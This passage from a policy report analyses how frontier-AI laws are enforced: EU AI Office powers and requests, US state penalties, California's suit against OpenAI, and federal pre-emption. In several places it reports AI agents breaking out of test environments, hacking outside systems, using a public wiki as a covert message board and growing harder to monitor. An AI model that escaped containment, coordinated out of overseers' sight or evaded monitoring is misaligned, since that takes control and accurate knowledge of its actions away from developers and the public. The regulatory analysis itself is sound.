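By that measure, the EU did badly with the GPAI duties. The Act required the Code of Practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, but it came out ten weeks late. The guidelines on which models the duties cover followed on 18 July, and the template for training summaries on 24 July, nine days before providers had to use it. DAC Beachcroft records that the Commission still refused to pause the duties.

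Legislators then postponed the high-risk rules because the standards were late, though they had not postponed the GPAI rules. The difference is defensible because few companies provide GPAI models, most of the leading ones can afford large legal teams, and they had a code to follow and a year without fines. The high-risk rules cover far more companies, many of them small, and these companies would have faced national regulators without standards or any comparable substitute.

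Postponement puts companies that prepared for August 2026 at a disadvantage, because they spent money that their slower competitors saved. They may wait next time, and others may expect legislators to move the dates again. It is too early to know whether that expectation is slowing preparations for December 2027. However, the first harmonised standard has been in effect since October 2026, so companies have less excuse for delay than before.

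### Legal deadlines and model generations

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 just over five months later. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four months later. The following comparison estimates how many model generations would pass, at that pace, during the waiting periods in these laws.

| Waiting period | Length | Model generations |
|---|---|---|
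| California SB 53, signature to application | 3 months | Less than 1 |
| EU marking duty, extra time for older systems | 4 months | About 1 |
| EU GPAI duties, application to enforcement | 12 months | 2 or 3 |
| Illinois audit, signature to application | 18 months | 3 or 4 |
| EU GPAI duties, extra time for older models | 24 months | About 5 |

A developer in Illinois could therefore release three or four generations of models after the law is signed and before the first audit starts. In the EU, a model from October 2025 could be two generations old by the time the AI Office can fine its provider, and an order to improve its safeguards would then protect fewer users.

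The two-year period for older GPAI models matters less than its length suggests, because companies withdraw most of their old models from sale. But they can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released for download in July 2024, took about 3.8 x 10^25 operations to train, nearly four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Meta has until August 2027 to meet the GPAI duties for it, and by then people will have been running their own copies for three years.

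## Penalties, powers and the first enforcement

A deadline changes little unless an authority can act when a company misses it. To enforce a duty, the authority needs wording clear enough to prove a breach, a way to discover it, powers to investigate and correct it, a sanction that matters to the company, and the staff and will to act. No law on frontier AI yet provides all five.

### What the Commission can do to a provider

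The European Commission enforces the duties of GPAI providers through the AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) traces the Commission's powers to four articles of the AI Act.

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
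| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission will usually start with a request under Article 91. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so press reports about a rogue agent are not enough for it to order better safeguards.

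The Commission can also discuss the problem with the provider before issuing an order. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. In an FAQ quoted by Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool.

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching Articles 53 and 55, and also for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers, denying access to a model or ignoring an order. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), refusing an information request is enough on its own for a fine, wherever the provider has its headquarters. These procedural offences are easier to prove than poor testing. For example, the Commission would need only a provider's reply and a bad test result to show that the reply left the result out.

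The marking and labelling rules carry the same maximum fine for companies, and fines of up to €750,000 for EU institutions, according to EEAS's *Safer and more transparent AI*. More authorities share the enforcement of these rules. The European Commission says the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office therefore supervises Anthropic's watermark in Claude, while a national authority supervises a small image app built on another company's model.

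### The first requests for information

On 31 July 2026, two days before its powers began, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about their hacking incidents, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The title could mislead companies used to EU competition law, under which they may leave a "simple request" unanswered and risk a fine only if they answer falsely. Article 101 of the AI Act does not exempt unanswered requests from fines.

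Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests that week without naming the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Borak (2026) counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of questions covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, and another covered copyright and transparency.

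OpenAI and Anthropic may not have been among the first recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen also reports that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. But in October, Virkkunen described the recipients as providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission has not published a list of recipients.

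On 5 September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

On 11 September, Regnier said more bluntly that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that, in extreme cases, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. But Regnier was describing a power in the Act and did not threaten to use it against any particular model. He also said the Act was "fully enforced", which was premature because the Commission had so far only asked questions.

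*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic by 9 October. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that month that the requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models.

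The Commission sent a second round of requests in November, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 25 November, Regnier confirmed that each company had received two requests and answered both, but he refused to disclose the number of incidents (Yam News, 2026, *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*).

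Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could answer that the Act exempts research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. By early December, it had found no breach and fined nobody under these rules.

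A fine could take years. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. At that pace, a decision on OpenAI would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be several generations old.

### The AI Office's staff

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. Agence Europe had reported in June that about 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, so the numbers had barely changed as enforcement approached.

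Together, the two teams have 72 people, or just over two for each company that received a request in August. Those people also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, and prepare any legal case. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for active enforcement, estimated that about 35 people were working on enforcement. She wants them to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That would use the staff well but leave most providers with little reason to fear an inspection.

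The Office does have help. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, and it can consult a panel of 60 independent experts. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September. The Office has also opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other firms' models.

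But much of what the Office knows comes from the companies it supervises. In November, The Future Society and two other groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, such as their compute use and evaluation results. Without such checks, a provider could avoid the systemic-risk duties by understating its training compute, and a request for information might only produce the same false figure.

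It is uncertain whether the Commission is willing to fine a large American company under the AI Act. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The fine shows that the Commission will sometimes risk retaliation, but it may be less willing to do so over the AI Act, which is untested and has a disputed research exemption. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* likewise argues that the Office's early choices will affect how seriously providers take the Code of Practice.

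### Companies that did not sign the Code

OpenAI signed the Code of Practice and Meta did not. Articles 53 and 55 bind both companies, and both face the same maximum fine, but the Commission would discover and prove a breach differently for each.

Suppose OpenAI and Meta each release a model with systemic risk without looking for an outside evaluator. OpenAI's Model Report would reveal the omission, and the AI Office could point to the commitment OpenAI had broken. Meta has no duty to send a Model Report, so the Office would have to ask for its documentation. Meta could then argue that Article 55 requires an evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators. The Office would have to show that the state of the art requires them.

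A company that signs the Code therefore makes the evidence against it easier to collect. In return, it can expect fewer requests for information, and under Article 101 the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. That will probably help a signatory that made an honest mistake, but is unlikely to help one that ignored its commitments.

xAI falls between the two, because it signed only the chapter on safety and security. On copyright and transparency, it has to show compliance in its own way, as Meta does. Staying outside the Code has not kept Meta out of view either. Borak lists it with Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents before the first requests.

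### Penalties in the American states

The American state laws set penalties in fixed amounts, whatever the size of the company.

| Law | Maximum civil penalty | Who can sue for it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General |
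| California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels |

New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or uncorrected disclosure statement. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have set the main penalties ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million.

SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the law sets no penalty for a smaller one that publishes no transparency report or fails to report an incident.

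The number of violations may matter more than the amount of each penalty. Under California's labelling law, a company with no detection tool between 2 August and 2 December 2026 would owe at most $610,000 (122 days at $5,000 a day) if a court counted one violation a day. If the court counted every unmarked picture, the total could be far higher.

Someone harmed by a model cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law, because both expressly rule out a private right of action. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law has no such express bar, as Wilson Sonsini points out. This may leave limited room for private suits under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property sue over "unlawful" business practices. A plaintiff could argue that a breach of SB 53 is one. Employees who sue over retaliation under SB 53 can recover their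 lawyers' fees.

None of the three states can inspect a model the way the AI Office can. An attorney general can subpoena documents and then has to persuade a court. In November 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025).

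### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards.

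Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) and Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) both report that the complaint relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and has traditionally applied to harms such as pollution. Neither account lists SB 53 among the laws Bonta invoked.

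California's lawyers could still use SB 53 in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and a breach of another statute can prove a claim under it. But they have asked for penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, which are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation.

Bonta has not explained the choice, but there are plausible reasons for it. Under SB 53 the state can seek only a civil penalty, whereas in this suit the state is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations. SB 53's duties also fit the break-in badly. Nobody died, so most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not apply, and a case based on OpenAI's own framework would depend on exactly what OpenAI promised in it. The state's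 claim that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices fits SB 53 better, but the law bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework.

Here too, the penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $5 billion. California courts have sometimes counted large numbers of violations. In 2022, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication.

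OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out his company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in. Publishing them may persuade a judge that OpenAI did not act in bad faith, but it would not excuse an earlier misleading statement.

Bonta also had leverage from a binding agreement that OpenAI signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement contains security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pennsylvania joined a 15-member coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition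 Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Pennsylvania has no frontier-AI law, so it would have to rely on general laws if it went to court.

### Allegations under SB 53

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a private group that monitors AI companies, made the best-known allegation of a breach of SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, but that it required those safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods.

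If the framework OpenAI wrote supports both readings, Attorney General Bonta has to prove that OpenAI's reading is wrong. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have brought a case for SB 53's penalties against OpenAI or anyone else.

### China and South Korea

Chinese regulators act often, mostly against illegal content and unregistered services. The generative AI measures let them issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and refer to older laws on cybersecurity and data for other penalties. In June 2025, the Cyberspace Administration reported the results of the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI. It had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and penalised about 3,700 accounts. These figures are evidence that the regulator has the staff and the will to enforce its rules, but they are little guide to its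 enforcement on dangerous capabilities, which its prescribed tests hardly cover.

South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won (about $20,000). Companies can be fined for failing to tell users about generative AI, failing to appoint a required local representative or disobeying a corrective order. Even after the ministry's suspension of fines ends, they will be too small to matter much to a large developer, so the ministry will have to rely on its orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

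The table applies the five conditions for enforcement to each law.

| Law | Clear duty | Ways to detect a breach | Powers | Sanction | Staff and will |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, GPAI duties | Broad, with detail in a voluntary code | Information requests, Model Reports, tip-offs | Strong | Large fines, loss of the market | Small staff, no decision yet |
| California SB 53 | Depends on the company's framework | Published documents, whistleblowers | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Small fines | Willing to sue, so far under other laws |
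| New York RAISE Act | Depends on the company's framework | Published documents, incident reports | Lawsuits, and rules on reporting | Small fines | Not tested before 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Depends on the company's framework | The same, with audits from 2028 | Lawsuits | Small fines | Not tested before 2027 |
| China, generative AI and labelling measures | Precise on content and labels | Registration, checks by platforms | Strong | Suspension of the service | Very active on content |
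| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Fairly broad | Reports to the ministry | Investigations and orders | Very small fines | Fines suspended |

### Fines for a company with $50 billion in turnover

For a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion, the EU's maximum fine is

0.03 x $50 billion = $1.5 billion

SB 53 caps the penalty for one violation at $1 million, which is 0.002% of the company's annual turnover, or less than eleven minutes of revenue. The European maximum equals about eleven days of revenue. To match it, California would have to prove 1,500 violations and win the maximum penalty for each.

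What matters to a company deciding whether to break a rule is the expected penalty:

expected penalty = chance of a penalty x size of the penalty

Suppose the company has promised two weeks of red-teaming and could earn an extra $50 million by stopping after one. In California, breaking the promise would be profitable even if the company were certain to be caught, because a $1 million penalty would leave it with $49 million. The Attorney General would have to find 50 separate violations to remove the gain. In New York or Illinois, a $3 million penalty for a repeat violation would still leave $47 million.

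In the EU, the risk of a maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of being fined that much was more than one in 30. But Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, and one missing week of tests would probably not lead to the maximum. If the company expected a fine of $75 million instead, the chance would have to exceed two in three. Nobody can estimate the chance reliably until the Commission has fined someone, but with about two staff per company, it is probably much lower than two in three.

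Basing the maximum fine on turnover also works badly for some developers. A new company with no revenue could be fined up to €15 million, which could ruin it, while a rich company with little revenue in a given year might barely notice the same fine.

### Costs other than fines

Fines are only part of the harm an enforcement case can do to a developer. Supporters of the American laws can argue that developers worry more about damage to their reputation, the release of documents in court and losing access to customers than about the fines.

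The argument about documents has the best evidence. Bonta's investigators served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and within seven weeks his complaint revealed a figure for lost control of agents about three times the one OpenAI had published. A company that expects a court to read its internal messages has a reason to keep its public statements accurate, even if the penalty is trivial. Internal documents can also help other people sue for their own losses under ordinary law. But a case may settle before much evidence comes out, and a judge can keep trade secrets confidential.

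Reputation is a less reliable deterrent. Hospitals, banks and governments may avoid a supplier if a court finds that it broke its safety promises. But here OpenAI itself announced the break-in on 21 July, almost four months before the lawsuit. Most of the damage to its reputation came from the break-in and would have happened without any frontier-AI law. Skipping a week of red-teaming harms a company's reputation only if outsiders learn of it.

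Losing access to the European market could cost more than any fine. If the $50 billion company earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU, or $10 billion a year, withdrawing all its models there for 55 days would cost it as much in revenue as the maximum fine. The Commission would hesitate to order a full withdrawal, because European businesses that had built products on those models would lose access to them. It could more believably threaten to restrict one dangerous feature or delay one new model.

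California has no comparable power under SB 53, but the court hearing the state's case could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. For a company that tests constantly, an order to isolate every test environment might cost far more than $400,000 and would do more to prevent another break-in.

These consequences make the low American penalties less of a defect than their size suggests, but they do not make breaches easier to discover. A company that expects nobody to find out it skipped a week of red-teaming has no reason to worry about a fine, a subpoena or a recall.

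## Federal pre-emption and constitutional challenges to the US state laws

Congress could override the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, or a court could strike them down.

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can state in the statute which state laws it pre-empts. If it doesn't, courts mainly ask whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs the federal one. For example, if Congress required incident reports within 72 hours and said nothing about state law, California's 15-day limit would probably survive, because a developer could comply with both by reporting within 72 hours.

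A president cannot pre-empt a state law by executive order alone, because an order only directs federal officials in using powers they already have. State AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen noted in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025).

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs agencies to act against state AI laws until Congress passes one.

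The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment. That description could cover SB 53. The list was due on 11 March 2026 and had not appeared by 24 April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Other parts of the order depend on the list. For example, the Federal Communications Commission must consider a federal disclosure standard that would pre-empt state laws, but only after Commerce publishes the list. The Commission would also need authority from Congress to adopt such a standard, because Congress created it to regulate communications, not AI models.

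The order also created a task force of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up on 9 January 2026, according to Mondaq (2026). The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, describes a referral from the Commerce Department as the necessary first step. But the order itself lets the Attorney General challenge any state AI law that conflicts with the president's policy.

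On 24 April, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the department argues that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling discrimination. That argument would not work against the three frontier laws, which do not regulate discrimination.

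As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued to block SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and no court has ruled on their validity.

Under the order, states with laws on the list are also to lose access to part of a $42.45 billion federal broadband programme, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". About $20 billion was on hold in June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). On 30 September, states were still waiting for full rules on using the money, as Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

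Lawfare notes that the order bases this condition on the parts of the broadband statute about approving states' plans and using the funds. A state could argue that those provisions have nothing to do with AI safety and that only Congress can add such a condition. Even a lawful condition would not override a state's law, so California could refuse the money and keep SB 53.

### Safety reports as compelled speech

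A developer that wanted to strike down SB 53 under the First Amendment could argue as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects companies, as well as people, from having to say things they would rather not say.
2. A frontier AI framework is speech, because the developer must write and publish its views on what its models could do and how it will manage the danger.
3. Courts apply a relaxed test to forced disclosures of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service, under the Supreme Court's *Zauderer* decision of 1985. A judgement about catastrophic risk is neither.
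4. The state must therefore meet a much stricter test. It fails, because it could have collected the information in confidence or run its own tests.

The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, California's law on training-data disclosure. xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to MLex (2026), he wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on the First Amendment, but not a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported that he also criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

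The ruling is a weak precedent for either side because it left the law's constitutionality undecided and better evidence might have changed the result. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute has urged the court to apply the relaxed test to laws that help spread accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit's decision will bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois.

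AB 2013 mostly requires disclosure of facts, such as where a dataset came from. The safety framework required by SB 53 involves more judgement, so the third premise fits that law better. Two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 also help a challenger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a duty on social networks to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty on websites to assess whether they might expose children to harmful content, even though those assessments went to the state in confidence. The second decision weakens the fourth premise's suggestion that confidential reporting would be acceptable.

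California has a good reply. In both cases the judges worried that the state was using reports to influence which lawful opinions people could read. SB 53 instead concerns mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, and a framework mainly describes what a company does with its own product. The state's interest is also much stronger than in AB 2013. xAI's trade-secret argument would be weaker against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets. The challenge to the requirement to publish frameworks is serious but more likely to fail than succeed. The ban on misleading statements is safer still, because the First Amendment gives little protection to deceptive commercial claims.

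Watermarking requirements are easier to defend in court than framework requirements, because a watermark identifies the system that made an image, a fact few people would call controversial. California's SB 942 also lets users decide whether to add a visible label. Making that label compulsory would be legally riskier. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the required label would have filled the whole screen of a parody video.

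### One state's rules and interstate commerce

The second constitutional argument rests on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. A state rule is invalid if its burden on that commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. A challenger would argue that a California rule affects customers in Texas, because a company trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere.

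The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to make in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to tightly confined sows, although farms in other states supply nearly all the pork Californians eat. The justices unanimously rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it controls business elsewhere. A majority also dismissed the producers' claim that the burden was excessive.

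SB 53 is easier to defend than the pork law. It treats local and outside companies alike, several of the companies it covers have their headquarters in California, and publishing a report costs far less than rebuilding barns. The constitutional challenge would be stronger if obeying one state's law meant breaking another's, but the three frontier laws do not conflict in this way.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

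Congress can pre-empt state laws, which the executive order cannot do. The most developed federal proposal is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in the House on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

Much of the bill copies the state laws. It uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations and requires frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and annual audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which no state official can do under SB 53. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt.

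The bill's main addition is that "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must each hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that set its biological threshold too high for its models to reach could pass an Illinois audit, but a federal verifier would have to judge the threshold itself.

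The developer must then tell the verifier what it will do about any recommendations. The bill penalises developers for failing to respond, but it penalises them for changing nothing only if the Under Secretary's regulations make corrective action compulsory. The verifier is immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe it failed to foresee, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. This immunity may attract firms to verification, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

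The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use in response to an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could face up to ten years in prison.

The pre-emption clause bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. It also forbids states to "enforce" such obligations, and the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A state could argue that "new" exempts laws already in force, but both points weigh against that reading.

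SB 942, AB 2013 and SB 53's whistleblower rules would probably survive, because they fall outside the three areas. So would general laws such as the one California is using against OpenAI.

The clause has two defects. First, it covers developers of any AI model, while the federal duties cover only models above 10^26 operations. Nobody could then require a safety report on a Claude model trained with 6 x 10^25 operations, however capable it was. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it.

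The second is timing. Pre-emption would begin on enactment because the bill sets no later date, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework. If the president signed the bill in March 2027, California could no longer enforce its framework duty from that month, and the federal duty would not start until March 2028. Congress could avoid this one-year gap by ending each state duty only when its federal replacement applies.

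### Other federal proposals

A broader draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, could also pre-empt all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would bar states from regulating model development for three years and override AB 2013 as well.

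Other bills would create federal powers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

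Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to go further than the FRONTIER Act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

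David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage, often to keep out competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some basis, because a round of outside testing may cost a newcomer nearly as much as it costs Anthropic, which has far more revenue to pay for it. But the compulsory wait would mostly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and give their rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's interest in the rules is a reason to examine who they exempt and who writes the tests, but it does not show that the tests are unnecessary.

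### One national rule or several state laws

Supporters of pre-emption say that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. S&P Global reports that two Republican members of Congress called New York a "de facto national regulator" because of the RAISE Act, and that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025. A start-up may struggle to follow so many laws, but most do not regulate frontier models, and the three that do are very similar.

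| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue a year | Same | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Framework | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes, from 2028 | Yes, with federal minimum requirements |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
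| Disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Some accounts exaggerate the differences between the state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that New York's law covers only models with more than $100 million in compute costs and sets its casualty threshold at 100 people. Those figures come from the 2025 bill before it was amended.

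A developer that writes one detailed framework, reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois has done most of what all three states require. The argument that developers face a patchwork of state laws is therefore weak against the current frontier laws. It is stronger as a prediction, because California's AB 1 would lower the compute threshold and place evaluators inside companies, and the three states' attorneys general could interpret the same wording differently.

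The case for keeping the state laws is that no federal statute yet imposes these duties, and the White House Accord is voluntary. Removing them now would leave American frontier developers with no binding duty outside Europe to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI while preserving states' ability to oversee the industry, according to *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026).

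A national law with equal or stronger duties would be better than three similar state laws. It would cover developers wherever they operate, and a federal agency could afford more experts than a state office. But cancelling the state duties without replacing them would be worse than leaving the state laws in place.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges strong AI legislation now much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

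Unless H.R. 9925 passes in the next few weeks, it will expire with the present Congress and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump wants pre-emption, but Democrats have little reason to grant it without strong federal duties in return. Some Republicans oppose it too, and the Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". The most plausible bargain would trade federal duties for limited pre-emption, as the FRONTIER Act does, and Democrats can now press for a narrower clause. New York's duties and most of Illinois's will start on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.
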